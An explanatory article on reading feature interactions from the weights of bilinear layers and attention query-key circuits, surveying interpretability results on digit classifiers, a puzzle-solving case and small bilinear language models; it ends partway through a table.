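# Reading feature interactions from weights: bilinear layers and attention query-key circuits

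## What a feature interaction is and how weights can show it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate results of its calculation, and they change with every input. A feature interaction occurs where the network combines two of these intermediate results so that the effect of one depends on the other. Some researchers look for interactions in the weights, which apply to all inputs, while others trace them through the activations one input at a time.

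### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. Much later work uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, each token position has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds its output to this vector, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that might come next.

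Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the stream's size. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical language model's parameters, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023).

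Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query vector, and the key matrix turns the stream at that position and every earlier one into key vectors. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions. The softmax function converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The value matrix turns the stream at each of the same positions into a value vector, and the head averages these vectors, weighted by the attention pattern. The output matrix then turns the average into a vector that the head adds to the current position's stream.

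A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something recognisable, such as "negation" or "name of an aunt". Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To separate the features, researchers train auxiliary networks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder has much the same form, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

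### Adding and multiplying

Suppose a model should raise the score of "good" when "not" and "bad" appear together, but leave it unchanged when either appears alone. Let n and b be the activations of a "not" feature and a "bad" feature, each either 0 or 1 for simplicity. An additive rule raises the score by αn + βb for some fixed α and β. Since neither word alone may change the score, α and β must both be zero, so the pair has no effect either. The product n × b works because it equals 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise.

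The size of an interaction here is the combined effect of two features minus the sum of their separate effects. It is zero for any additive rule and 1 for the product.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a case of this kind in a six-layer language model trained on short, simple stories. One group of features responds to negation words. Another promotes words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad" as the next token. Together, the two groups strongly activate an output feature that instead promotes "good", "safe" and "nice", while the weights that pair each group with itself are negligible. Pearce and colleagues compare this to an AND gate, which is on only when both its inputs are on. They say they cherry-picked the example, so it shows that a trained network can contain such an interaction, but not how common such interactions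 are.

### Why a ReLU hides an interaction and a product does not

An ordinary MLP layer can get the same result without multiplying the two features together. Its nonlinear function is often a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If no other features are present, a unit that computes ReLU(n + b − 1) matches n × b in all four cases.

The difference appears when a third feature feeds the same unit, which happens constantly in a network whose features overlap. Let p be a feature for past tense, with a weight of 1. The ReLU unit now computes ReLU(n + b + p − 1). If p enters one side of the product with the same weight, the product unit computes (n + p) × b.

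| Unit | "Not" without "bad" | "Bad" without "not" | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, past tense off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, past tense on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Product, past tense off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, past tense on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the ReLU unit, the past-tense feature by itself brings the sum up to the threshold. "Not" and "bad" then simply add and no longer interact, although no weight has changed. Whether these two features interact therefore depends on what else is active. With past tense included, the product expands to nb + pb. This adds an interaction between past tense and "bad", but the coefficient of nb is still 1 on every input.

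Sharkey makes the point for whole layers. The output of a ReLU layer can be written as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where x is the input, W is the weight matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector m(x) is a list of switches, with 1 for each unit whose input is positive and 0 for the others. Given the switches, the rest is linear, and we can work out the effect of any feature from W. But the only general way to find the switches is to run the layer on the input, and every active feature helps set them. A layer of a thousand units has up to 2 to the power 1,000 possible settings. Smoother functions such as GELU, common in language models, replace the on-off switches with graded multipliers, which also depend on the whole input.

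A bilinear layer has no such function. It computes (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), the product of two linear maps of the same input, so the part that acts as the multiplier is itself linear. Suppose the input is a sum of features, where feature i has direction dᵢ and activation aᵢ. The layer's output is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (W₁dᵢ) ⊙ (W₂dⱼ).

Although the activations aᵢ and aⱼ vary from input to input, the vector they multiply stays fixed, so anyone who has the weights and the feature directions can calculate it in advance. The sum includes the terms where i equals j, in which a feature pairs with itself. These coefficient vectors, taken over all pairs of features, form a three-way array called the bilinear tensor.

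Bilinear layers fall between linear layers and standard MLP layers. In a linear layer, each feature contributes independently. In a standard MLP layer, one feature's contribution can depend on all the others at once, in a way that no sum over pairs reproduces. In a bilinear layer, every feature can still interact with every other, but the output is exactly a sum over pairs of features.

An exact description of feature interactions can still be long, since a dictionary of 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct pairs for each output. Sharkey takes it as a working assumption of the field that people can understand linear maps of almost any size, if necessary by focusing on the largest coefficients. He argues that if they can't, the field has no hope of understanding neural networks anyway. That is fair up to a point, but it depends heavily on whether the largest coefficients are the important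 ones.

The attention heads of ordinary transformers already contain a product of this sort. An attention score multiplies a linear function of one position's residual stream by a linear function of another's. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the score therefore splits into a sum over pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. This split applies only to scores before the softmax. The share of attention a position gets after the softmax also depends on the scores of the other positions, so a large score for one pair of features does not guarantee that the head attends to that position.

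### Statements about weights and statements about one input

The coefficient of a pair of features can be used to calculate how much the two together add to a particular output, given how active each one is. This calculation holds for every input, but the coefficient doesn't show whether the two features are ever active together. A forward pass, which is a single run of a model on a single input, shows which features were active and what each contributed, but the same features might behave differently on a different text.

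Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the second gap with surnames. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish last names, active before an MLP layer, was important in activating some feature after it. We can't tell from this experiment whether English last names would also have activated the later feature, or whether there are sentences where the Polish feature is active and the later one is not. Averaging over many sentences gives a better general picture, but it loses information about how much the connection mattered in each one.

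Transcoders let Dunefsky and colleagues keep the two kinds of information apart. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the layer's input, and a decoder vector, which is what the feature adds to the layer's output. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is then a product of two factors:

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

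Unlike the activation, which varies with the input, the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. It is an example of what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight, the strength of a direct connection between two parts of a network, found by multiplying out the weights between them. The same method works for connections between tokens and features. Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature from the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these they could conclude, without looking at any sentence in which the feature was active, that it probably responds to Polish surnames. However, the calculation leaves out whatever attention contributes from the surrounding words.

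"Without looking at a single sentence" applies only to reading the connections between features from the weights, because the features themselves usually come from data. The transcoder had learned its features from a large body of text, and SAE features are learned the same way. Pearce and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, because in deep models they need SAEs to supply meaningful output directions before they can decompose the weights.

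### Three approaches

Sharkey proposed avoiding the trouble with ReLUs by building language models with bilinear layers, which don't use them. Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, trained such models and decomposed their weights. They argue that methods that depend on a dataset may fail on inputs unlike those in it, and that bilinear layers can replace ordinary MLP layers with little downside.

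Other researchers analyse the attention heads of unmodified models, where the product is already present. Elhage and colleagues showed how to treat each head as two separate matrices, one that determines where the head attends and one that determines what it copies from there. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restated both matrices in terms of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues divided the space that queries and keys share into a small number of interpretable components in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). They found that high attention scores arise where the features of a query and a key align within these components.

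The remaining approach is to trace single inputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw an attribution graph for each prompt, showing the active features and how much each contributed to the others and to the output. Kamath and colleagues extended the method to attention scores. This was partly a move away from weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that the main reason for studying attribution graphs was to avoid interference weights, connections that exist because features share dimensions and that don't help the model. Nobody at Anthropic seems to regard the move as permanent. Olah, Turner and Conerly also write that the most ambitious form of interpretability requires analyzing the whole model, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) opens with the hope of reading a network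 as one reads a computer program. The three approaches don't have rival groups of researchers; Olah, for example, has worked on both attention matrices and attribution graphs.

Researchers still disagree on three questions. The first is whether a large weight marks an interaction that the model uses or is a by-product of crowded dimensions. The second is whether an explanation of one input holds for others. Kamath and colleagues label heads by the role they play on the prompt under study, but do not generally expect a head to play only that role across a wider range of text. The third is whether bilinear models perform as well as standard ones. When Sharkey made his proposal in 2023, the favourable evidence came from models of about 120 million parameters, and he knew of no test at a larger scale.

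## Bilinear layers and how their weights are read

Bilinear layers are appealing because they let researchers study an MLP layer with linear algebra. Sharkey hoped this would help even if a large model can represent exponentially more features than it has neurons, as some researchers suspect, which would make it impossible to list them all. People can understand a computer program by reading its code, without listing every input it might receive. Similarly, a bilinear layer builds its output features by multiplying pairs of input features, so someone who understood how a small number of features combine might not need the full list. Sharkey calls this part of his note speculative.

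His other argument is stronger. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their description of transformers because the nonlinear function prevented them from using the same algebra, but that algebra works with a bilinear layer. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP layer receives the token's own embedding plus what each attention head brings from other positions. Multiplying two copies of that sum gives terms for the embedding with itself, the embedding with each head's contribution, and each pair of heads. The weights in every term are fixed, and only the tokens and attention patterns change with the input.

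Pearce and colleagues make the more practical argument that researchers can trace features through a bilinear layer without approximating it, whereas they have to approximate an ordinary MLP layer with either gradients or a transcoder.

### From two weight matrices to a table of interactions

Pearce and colleagues write the layer as g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where W and V are its two weight matrices. Consider a single hidden unit, and let w and v be its rows in W and V. The unit's value is the product of two dot products, which we can rearrange:

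(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix wvᵀ is wᵢvⱼ, which is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ in the unit's value. Pearce and colleagues call wvᵀ an interaction matrix because its entries show how much the product of each pair of inputs contributes.

Single hidden units are rarely what anyone wants to explain. In a transformer, a further matrix P, the down-projection, mixes the hidden units into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. P is linear, so we can multiply it in beforehand. For any output direction u, such as the score of one class or the direction of one feature, the interaction matrix is a weighted sum of the matrices of the hidden units:

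Q = Σₐ (u·pₐ) wₐvₐᵀ,

where pₐ is column a of P. The layer's output along u is then xᵀQx. Stacking these matrices for every output dimension gives the bilinear tensor, with one axis for the output and two for the inputs.

The tensor is much bigger than the layer it describes. A layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units has about 3.1 million weights, while its tensor has 134 million entries. The full tensor doesn't have to be stored, because choosing a direction u reduces it to a single 512-by-512 matrix. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) remarks that interpretability uses tensors for description, while the rest of the field uses them for efficiency.

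We can also replace Q with its symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), without changing xᵀQx. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, a matrix with 1 in row i, column j and 0 in the mirrored position gives the same result as a matrix with ½ in both. The discarded part is A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), whose transpose is −A. Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero.

We can swap a unit's two rows, double one and halve the other, or reorder the units without changing the function a bilinear layer computes. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the fact that each quadratic function has exactly one symmetric tensor. Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function if and only if their symmetric tensors are equal.

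From this they built a score for comparing whole models by their weights. It equals 1 only when two models compute the same function up to a positive factor. To test it, they trained a classifier on SVHN, a dataset of digits photographed on house numbers, and then added a backdoor so that any image with a small black diamond in the corner was classified as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the backdoor, which only the diamond triggers. The weight-based score detected the change and showed that it affected the output for 9. The score needs no dataset, but it treats inputs as Gaussian noise, so a change that matters a lot on real images could have little effect on it.

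### Eigenvectors, and an AND gate

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues. If we call them eᵢ and λᵢ, with each eᵢ of length 1, then Q = Σᵢ λᵢeᵢeᵢᵀ and the output becomes

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)².

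For a layer with 512 inputs, the eigendecomposition replaces 131,328 distinct pairs of inputs with 512 squared terms, one for each eigenvector. The eigenvectors don't interact with each other. Those with positive eigenvalues can only raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues can only lower it.

The product of "not" and "bad" shows how squares can stand for an interaction. Let n be the activation of the negation feature and s that of the negative-sentiment feature, so that the output should be n × s. The symmetric interaction matrix has 0 in both diagonal positions, because neither feature interacts with itself, and ½ in the other two. Its eigenvalues are +½, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The output is therefore

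½((n + s)/√2)² − ½((n − s)/√2)² = ¼(n + s)² − ¼(n − s)².

| n | s | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When only one feature is active, it activates both eigenvectors equally, so the two terms cancel. When both are active, the difference n − s is zero and only the positive term remains. This makes the interaction an AND gate. The sentiment-negation features in Pearce and colleagues' language model have the same pattern of one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue.

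The eigenvalues also help in choosing which terms to leave out. Keeping the k terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the k-term approximation whose entries are closest to those of Q. If the largest eigenvalue left out has absolute value ε, the error in the output is at most ε times the squared length of x, for any input x. Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers might prove safety bounds along these lines, by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out. However, the approximation doesn't take into account which inputs occur in practice, and an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue contributes nothing if real inputs have no component along it.

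### What a researcher needs to know beforehand

How to read the tensor depends on which directions already have a meaning. If a researcher has features for both the layer's input and its output, for example from two sparse autoencoders, they can read the interactions directly from the tensor. For an output direction with matrix Q, two different input features with directions dᵢ and dⱼ and activations aᵢ and aⱼ contribute 2aᵢaⱼ(dᵢᵀQdⱼ). The factor of 2 appears because the sum includes the pair in both orders. Most pairs contribute nothing on any one input. If 30 features are active, only 465 pairs count, including each feature paired with itself.

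A researcher who has meaningful output directions but no input features can use the eigendecomposition to find the input directions that matter most for each output. A classifier already provides such output directions, because its final matrix has one row per class. If the output directions span the output space, the researcher can rebuild the whole tensor from their eigenvectors. Eigenvectors of the same output are orthogonal, but those of different outputs can overlap.

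Higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey suggested in 2023, can be used when neither input nor output directions are known. Pearce and colleagues use a simple version. They flatten each output's interaction matrix into one row of a table, then apply ordinary singular value decomposition to the table to find the most important combinations. Each combination consists of an output direction, an interaction matrix with its own eigenvectors, and a number for its importance.

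Pearce and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset of 70,000 small greyscale images. The most important output direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. The next separated digits by the slant of their top stroke. Less important directions picked out parts of digits that were harder to describe. They did not find the results any easier to interpret than a separate decomposition for each digit, though they expect the method to be more useful, and to need more computation, when there are many classes.

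### What biases add

The layer described so far can only multiply. Doubling its input always quadruples its output, reversing the input's sign changes nothing, and an input of zero gives zero. It therefore can't compute NOT, which has to give 1 when its input is 0. Adding a constant vector to each factor removes these limits:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c.

The first term on the right is the interaction, the bracket is linear in x, and the last term is constant. In an ordinary layer a bias only shifts a threshold, but here it also lets a single feature affect the output on its own. The analysis hardly changes, because appending a 1 to every input turns the biases into ordinary weights. The interaction matrix then gains a row and a column for the interactions between each input and the constant.

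Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that this didn't hurt performance. They also report that models often don't learn to use biases well, and instead learn quadratic patterns where a learned constant would have been simpler.

### Reading digit classifiers

Their main tests used deliberately simple networks, each made of a matrix that embeds the image, one bilinear layer, and a final matrix that gives a score for each class. They trained these on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. For each class, they took the matching row of the final matrix as the output direction, calculated its interaction matrix, and found the eigenvectors. They then mapped the eigenvectors back through the embedding to view each one as an image.

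Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For MNIST, the top positive eigenvector of a class usually looked like the whole digit or a characteristic curve in it. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places, and the next two responded to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors were less intuitive, but generally matched signs that the digit was not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right where the stroke should be.

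The Fashion-MNIST eigenvectors worked more like edge detectors, for instance around the gap between trouser legs. This is because the dot product of the eigenvector and the image is squared. An eigenvector has positive and negative regions, and an image that is bright in only one of them gives a large positive or negative dot product, which becomes positive when squared. If both regions are bright, their contributions cancel. An eigenvector with a positive region beside a negative one therefore responds to an edge but hardly at all to an even surface.

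Similar patterns appeared in five training runs with different random starting weights. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, where 1 means the same direction, and the similarity was higher for larger models. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier workshop paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), reported similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 between the top eigenvectors of a 30-dimensional model and those of a 300-dimensional one.

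A few eigenvectors also account for nearly all of the classifier's accuracy. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept 10 for each digit in a 300-dimensional model and lost less than 1% in accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the pictures, because a striking image could come from a direction the classifier barely uses.

Although the eigenvectors come from weights alone, they can help explain single predictions. Pearce and colleagues looked at a badly drawn 5 that the network classified correctly. The positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors suppressed it far less than the other digits, which an explanation listing only the evidence for 5 would have missed.

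Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, repeated the analysis on both datasets with a layer that passes one of the two factors through a mild nonlinear function. The leading eigenvectors still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, which is useful independent support for the patterns. But because of the nonlinear function, the eigenvectors no longer describe exactly what the layer computes.

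### Faults and hidden rules found in the weights

Inspecting a network's weights can reveal faults that don't show up in its accuracy. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network without regularisation (measures that discourage a network from memorising its training data), some eigenvectors put large weights on pixels at the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. The network had overfitted to a few unusual training images. Adding random noise to the training images removed the problem, but dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units, did not, even at rates above 0.5.

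In the workshop paper, adding noise at every layer raised accuracy only from 98.05% to 98.34%, so test scores would hardly have revealed the fault. This finding also counts somewhat against the method's more attractive pictures, because many different sets of weights perform about equally well on MNIST, and the readable ones came from networks trained with noise and a penalty on large weights. A bilinear layer's interactions can be read from its weights, but they may still be hard to interpret.

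Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors affected the classifier's decisions by using them to build masks, faint patterns added to an image. They calculated the masks from the weights, without training anything or running the network. The masks lowered accuracy and pushed answers towards a chosen digit, and did so more than shuffled versions of the masks. For the overfitted network, they could restrict the mask to the neglected pixels at the edge.

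Their most impressive demonstration concerns a puzzle that the researcher Stephen Casper set in 2023. Casper sorted MNIST images into two classes by a secret rule and trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, on the labels. He challenged others to recover the rule from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn (2023) did so in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*. They ran the dataset through the network and plotted the activations of a layer of 200 neurons, which formed a V shape. They then generated images that most strongly activated each neuron, and noticed that many resembled a 1 or its photographic negative. A picture of a 1 that Casper had supplied as a hint lay at the far end of one arm of the V. After some trial and error, they found that the rule puts an image in one class if it closely resembles either that particular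 1 or its negative, and in the other class if it resembles neither. Their formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

Pearce and colleagues couldn't apply their method to the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. They decomposed the difference between the two class scores and found a single large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target. Because the dot product is squared, the eigenvector responds to both the target and its negative. This is the whole rule except for a threshold, which the layer's bias supplied. Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to overfit the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

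Pearce and colleagues needed no data or hint to read the rule off the weights, which is an advantage. However, the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The rule "resembles this image or its negative" is very nearly the square of one dot product, which is what a single eigenvector computes. A single eigenvector could not have captured a rule about the number of closed loops in a digit. Pearce and colleagues also knew the answer before they looked, unlike Heimersheim and Hobbhahn.

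### Whether training keeps interactions apart

Researchers apply the decomposition described so far to a layer after it has been trained. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* that training itself tends to keep the components of a bilinear layer separate. If they are right, researchers should be able to delete one thing a network has learned without damaging the rest.

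Their argument supposes that training moves the interaction matrix Q towards a target Q*, following the gradient of the squared error in infinitely small steps, with Q stored as a product UVᵀ. The target is a sum of singular components, each consisting of a pair of directions and a strength sᵢ. Suppose Q is already a sum of the same components with different strengths cᵢ. Each strength then changes at the rate

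dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly U and V currently represent component i. The target strengths of the other components do not appear. Each component heads for its own target, and retraining with one of the targets set to zero removes that component alone. Much depends on the supposition that Q already lines up with the target's components. Nema and colleagues justify it by assuming that the weights start out small, and they give no guarantee beyond that idealised setting.

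Nema and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on a sum of two products, one combining parts 1 and 2 of the input and the other combining parts 2 and 3. In the bilinear network, each working neuron specialised in one of the products, while most neurons in a ReLU network responded to all three parts. They then removed neurons in order of their importance to the first product. In the bilinear network, they could eliminate almost all performance on that product and keep over 90% of the performance on the other, whereas in the ReLU network performance on both declined together.

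Other tests used arithmetic modulo 97. For addition, the correct interaction matrix has its energy spread evenly over a known set of frequencies, with an entropy of about 4.6. The bilinear network came closest, at about 3.5, while the ReLU and sigmoid networks stayed below 2. Nema and colleagues describe 3.5 as close to the ideal, though the remaining gap of about 1.1 is not small.

They also trained networks to move one place forward around a cycle of 400 positions, then applied the learned step repeatedly. The bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps, while the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks failed within 10. However, one factor of the bilinear layer received the position and the other received a constant task label. With one factor constant, the layer is in effect linear, so its success is poor evidence for the benefits of multiplication. In the clock arithmetic, too, each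 number went to its own factor, while the ReLU network had to separate the two numbers from one combined input. Separate inputs can't fully explain the bilinear network's advantage, since SwiGLU networks received the combined input and still did almost as well on the cycle. The test with two overlapping products is the most convincing, because both factors of the bilinear layer received the whole input.

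Nema and colleagues limit the claim to tasks with a clear algebraic structure. It is still unknown whether the components of a language model's layers would separate in the same way.

### Eigenvectors are not always features

The most serious objection to the eigendecomposition is that the eigenvectors for one output must be orthogonal, while features generally are not. Suppose a layer computes (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)², where f₁ and f₂ are two meaningful directions of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. The eigenvectors of its interaction matrix lie along f₁ + f₂, with eigenvalue 1.5, and f₁ − f₂, with eigenvalue 0.5. Together they reproduce the output exactly, but neither is a feature. The AND gate's eigenvectors are not features either, even though its two features are orthogonal. They are the sum and the difference of negation and negative sentiment, and a reader needs to know those two features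 already to make sense of them.

The weights determine the function completely, but not the best way to divide it into parts. The formula with f₁ and f₂ and the formula with the eigenvectors give the same matrix, so no mathematical analysis of the matrix alone can show which is better.

A single eigenvector can also have more than one meaning. Its dot product with the input is squared, so it responds equally to a pattern and its opposite. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative regions matched 1s with different slants. They expect this ambiguity to be worse in language models, where each input contains only a few of many possible features. The three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responded to horizontal lines across the middle probably cancelled this error,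 so reading the top eigenvector alone would be misleading.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest looking for a sparse set of directions instead of orthogonal ones. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, took a step in this direction by training autoencoders with quadratic features. Each feature is a weighted sum of a few squares (w·x)², whose directions w come from a shared dictionary and need not be orthogonal. A single square is large for inputs far from a flat surface through the origin, on either side. Adding two squares gives regions bounded by ellipses, and subtracting one from the other gives regions bounded by hyperbolas, so one feature can cover a curved region that an ordinary SAE would split among many features. For example, one of their features in the language model Qwen 3.5 responds to years.

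That removes the orthogonality, but the analysis depends on data again because the autoencoders learn from a model's activations. It also doesn't settle which parts are the right ones, because autoencoders trained under different assumptions found the same overall subspace but learned different dictionaries within it.

A milder problem is that, in deep models, researchers need SAEs to supply the output directions. This makes the analysis depend on data, but only in the choice of what to explain. The list of interactions for a chosen direction is exact.

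### Depth

Nearly all of these results come from networks with a single bilinear layer, trained on a task that even a linear model can do reasonably well. Stacking layers quickly makes the weights harder to read, because each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial the network computes. With three layers, the output can include products of up to eight inputs.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg extended their method to two layers by treating each eigenvector of the upper layer as an output direction for the lower one. This worked on MNIST, where each digit typically had only one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvector in the upper layer. But each eigenvector has its own full set of eigenvectors in the layer below, so a 300-dimensional network with three layers would have 27 million in the lowest layer for each output. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg doubt that the method would scale to large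 models without improvement.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoided the branching by simplifying all the layers together. They trained a three-layer bilinear network on SVHN, where a linear model reaches 23% accuracy, and could discard about 70% of the network's internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The top eigenvectors of the last layer, traced back to the image, looked like digits.

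The tracing was possible because the two lower layers were almost linear. About 90% of their interaction weight, measured by its norm, paired an input with the constant rather than with another input. Dooms and colleagues note that looking at each layer separately would have missed this. It also means that the network was effectively shallower than its number of layers suggests. A single bilinear layer reached 83.8% on the same task and three layers reached 85.4%, so the experiment does not show how readable a network would be if it relied more on its depth.

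## Bilinear language models and networks of many layers

Digit classifiers suit this method because their final matrix gives each class a meaningful output direction, and because a single layer can do most of the computation. Language models are harder to analyze this way because most of their layers write to a residual stream whose dimensions have no labels, and a prediction can depend on many layers of attention and multiplication.

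### A negation circuit in one layer

The sentiment-negation features that Pearce and colleagues cherry-picked come from a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on a cleaned version of TinyStories, a collection of stories.

To obtain features, they trained SAEs on the vectors that enter and leave the bilinear layers. Each SAE had 2,048 features and kept only the 30 most active ones on any input. As before, input feature i has direction dᵢ and activation aᵢ. On the output side, they used each feature's encoder vector, because that vector determines when the feature is active. If Qₖ is the interaction matrix for the encoder vector of output feature k, the feature's activation is

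zₖ = ReLU(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ dᵢᵀQₖdⱼ).

The ReLU is part of the SAE, not the layer. The coefficient dᵢᵀQₖdⱼ depends only on the weights of the layer and the SAEs. Each output feature has about 2.1 million such coefficients, one for each pair of input features, and a researcher can calculate them all and sort them by size. The formula leaves out any part of the layer's input that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

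The circuit is in layer 4 and has two output features, both active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One promotes "good" and similar words as the next token, and the other promotes "bad" and similar words. Their decoder vectors are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. Pearce and colleagues call the first the not-good feature because it promotes "good" after words like "not".

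The strongest interactions for the not-good feature are the ones already described, between negation and negative words. This makes sense in a story, because when the model expects an unpleasant word, a "not" makes a pleasant one fit better. A feature that promotes positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction. All these interactions are much larger than typical ones, which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

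Two eigenvalues of the interaction matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and they are close in form to the +½ and −½ of an ideal AND gate. Pearce and colleagues kept only the terms for the matrix's two large eigenvalues and compared the result with the feature's real activation. The correlation was 0.66, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variance, so much of the feature's behaviour still depends on the other 510 eigenvectors.

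Pearce and colleagues also compared the two eigenvectors with two directions that do not come from an SAE. One is the difference between the output directions for the tokens "bad" and "good", and the other is the layer's input when the text is just the word "not". Both lined up with the eigenvectors in the same way as the matching groups of SAE features did, which makes it less likely that the circuit is an artefact of the SAEs.

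The circuit covers one step of the computation. It doesn't explain how earlier layers detect that an unpleasant word is likely, or what later layers do with the result.

### How far a few eigenvectors go

Pearce and colleagues also took a layer about two thirds of the way up each of three models and approximated every output feature with its top eigenvectors. The models were the TinyStories model and two larger ones trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset. One of the larger models has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million parameters.

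A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's real activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. The features with low correlations were generally never very active.

This is stronger evidence than one chosen circuit, but the correlations include only inputs on which the feature was active. They were generally lower on other inputs, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to noise. An explanation of a feature should also account for when it stays off, which these correlations don't test. Having only a few eigenvectors also doesn't guarantee that anyone can say what each one means. Pearce and colleagues conclude that reading weights is viable even for large language models, which goes well beyond results from single layers of a model with 335 million parameters.

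The correlations also depended heavily on how long the SAE had trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs for layer 12 of the larger FineWeb model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors. In the table, "loss recovered" measures how much of the model's performance is kept when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real output.

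| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
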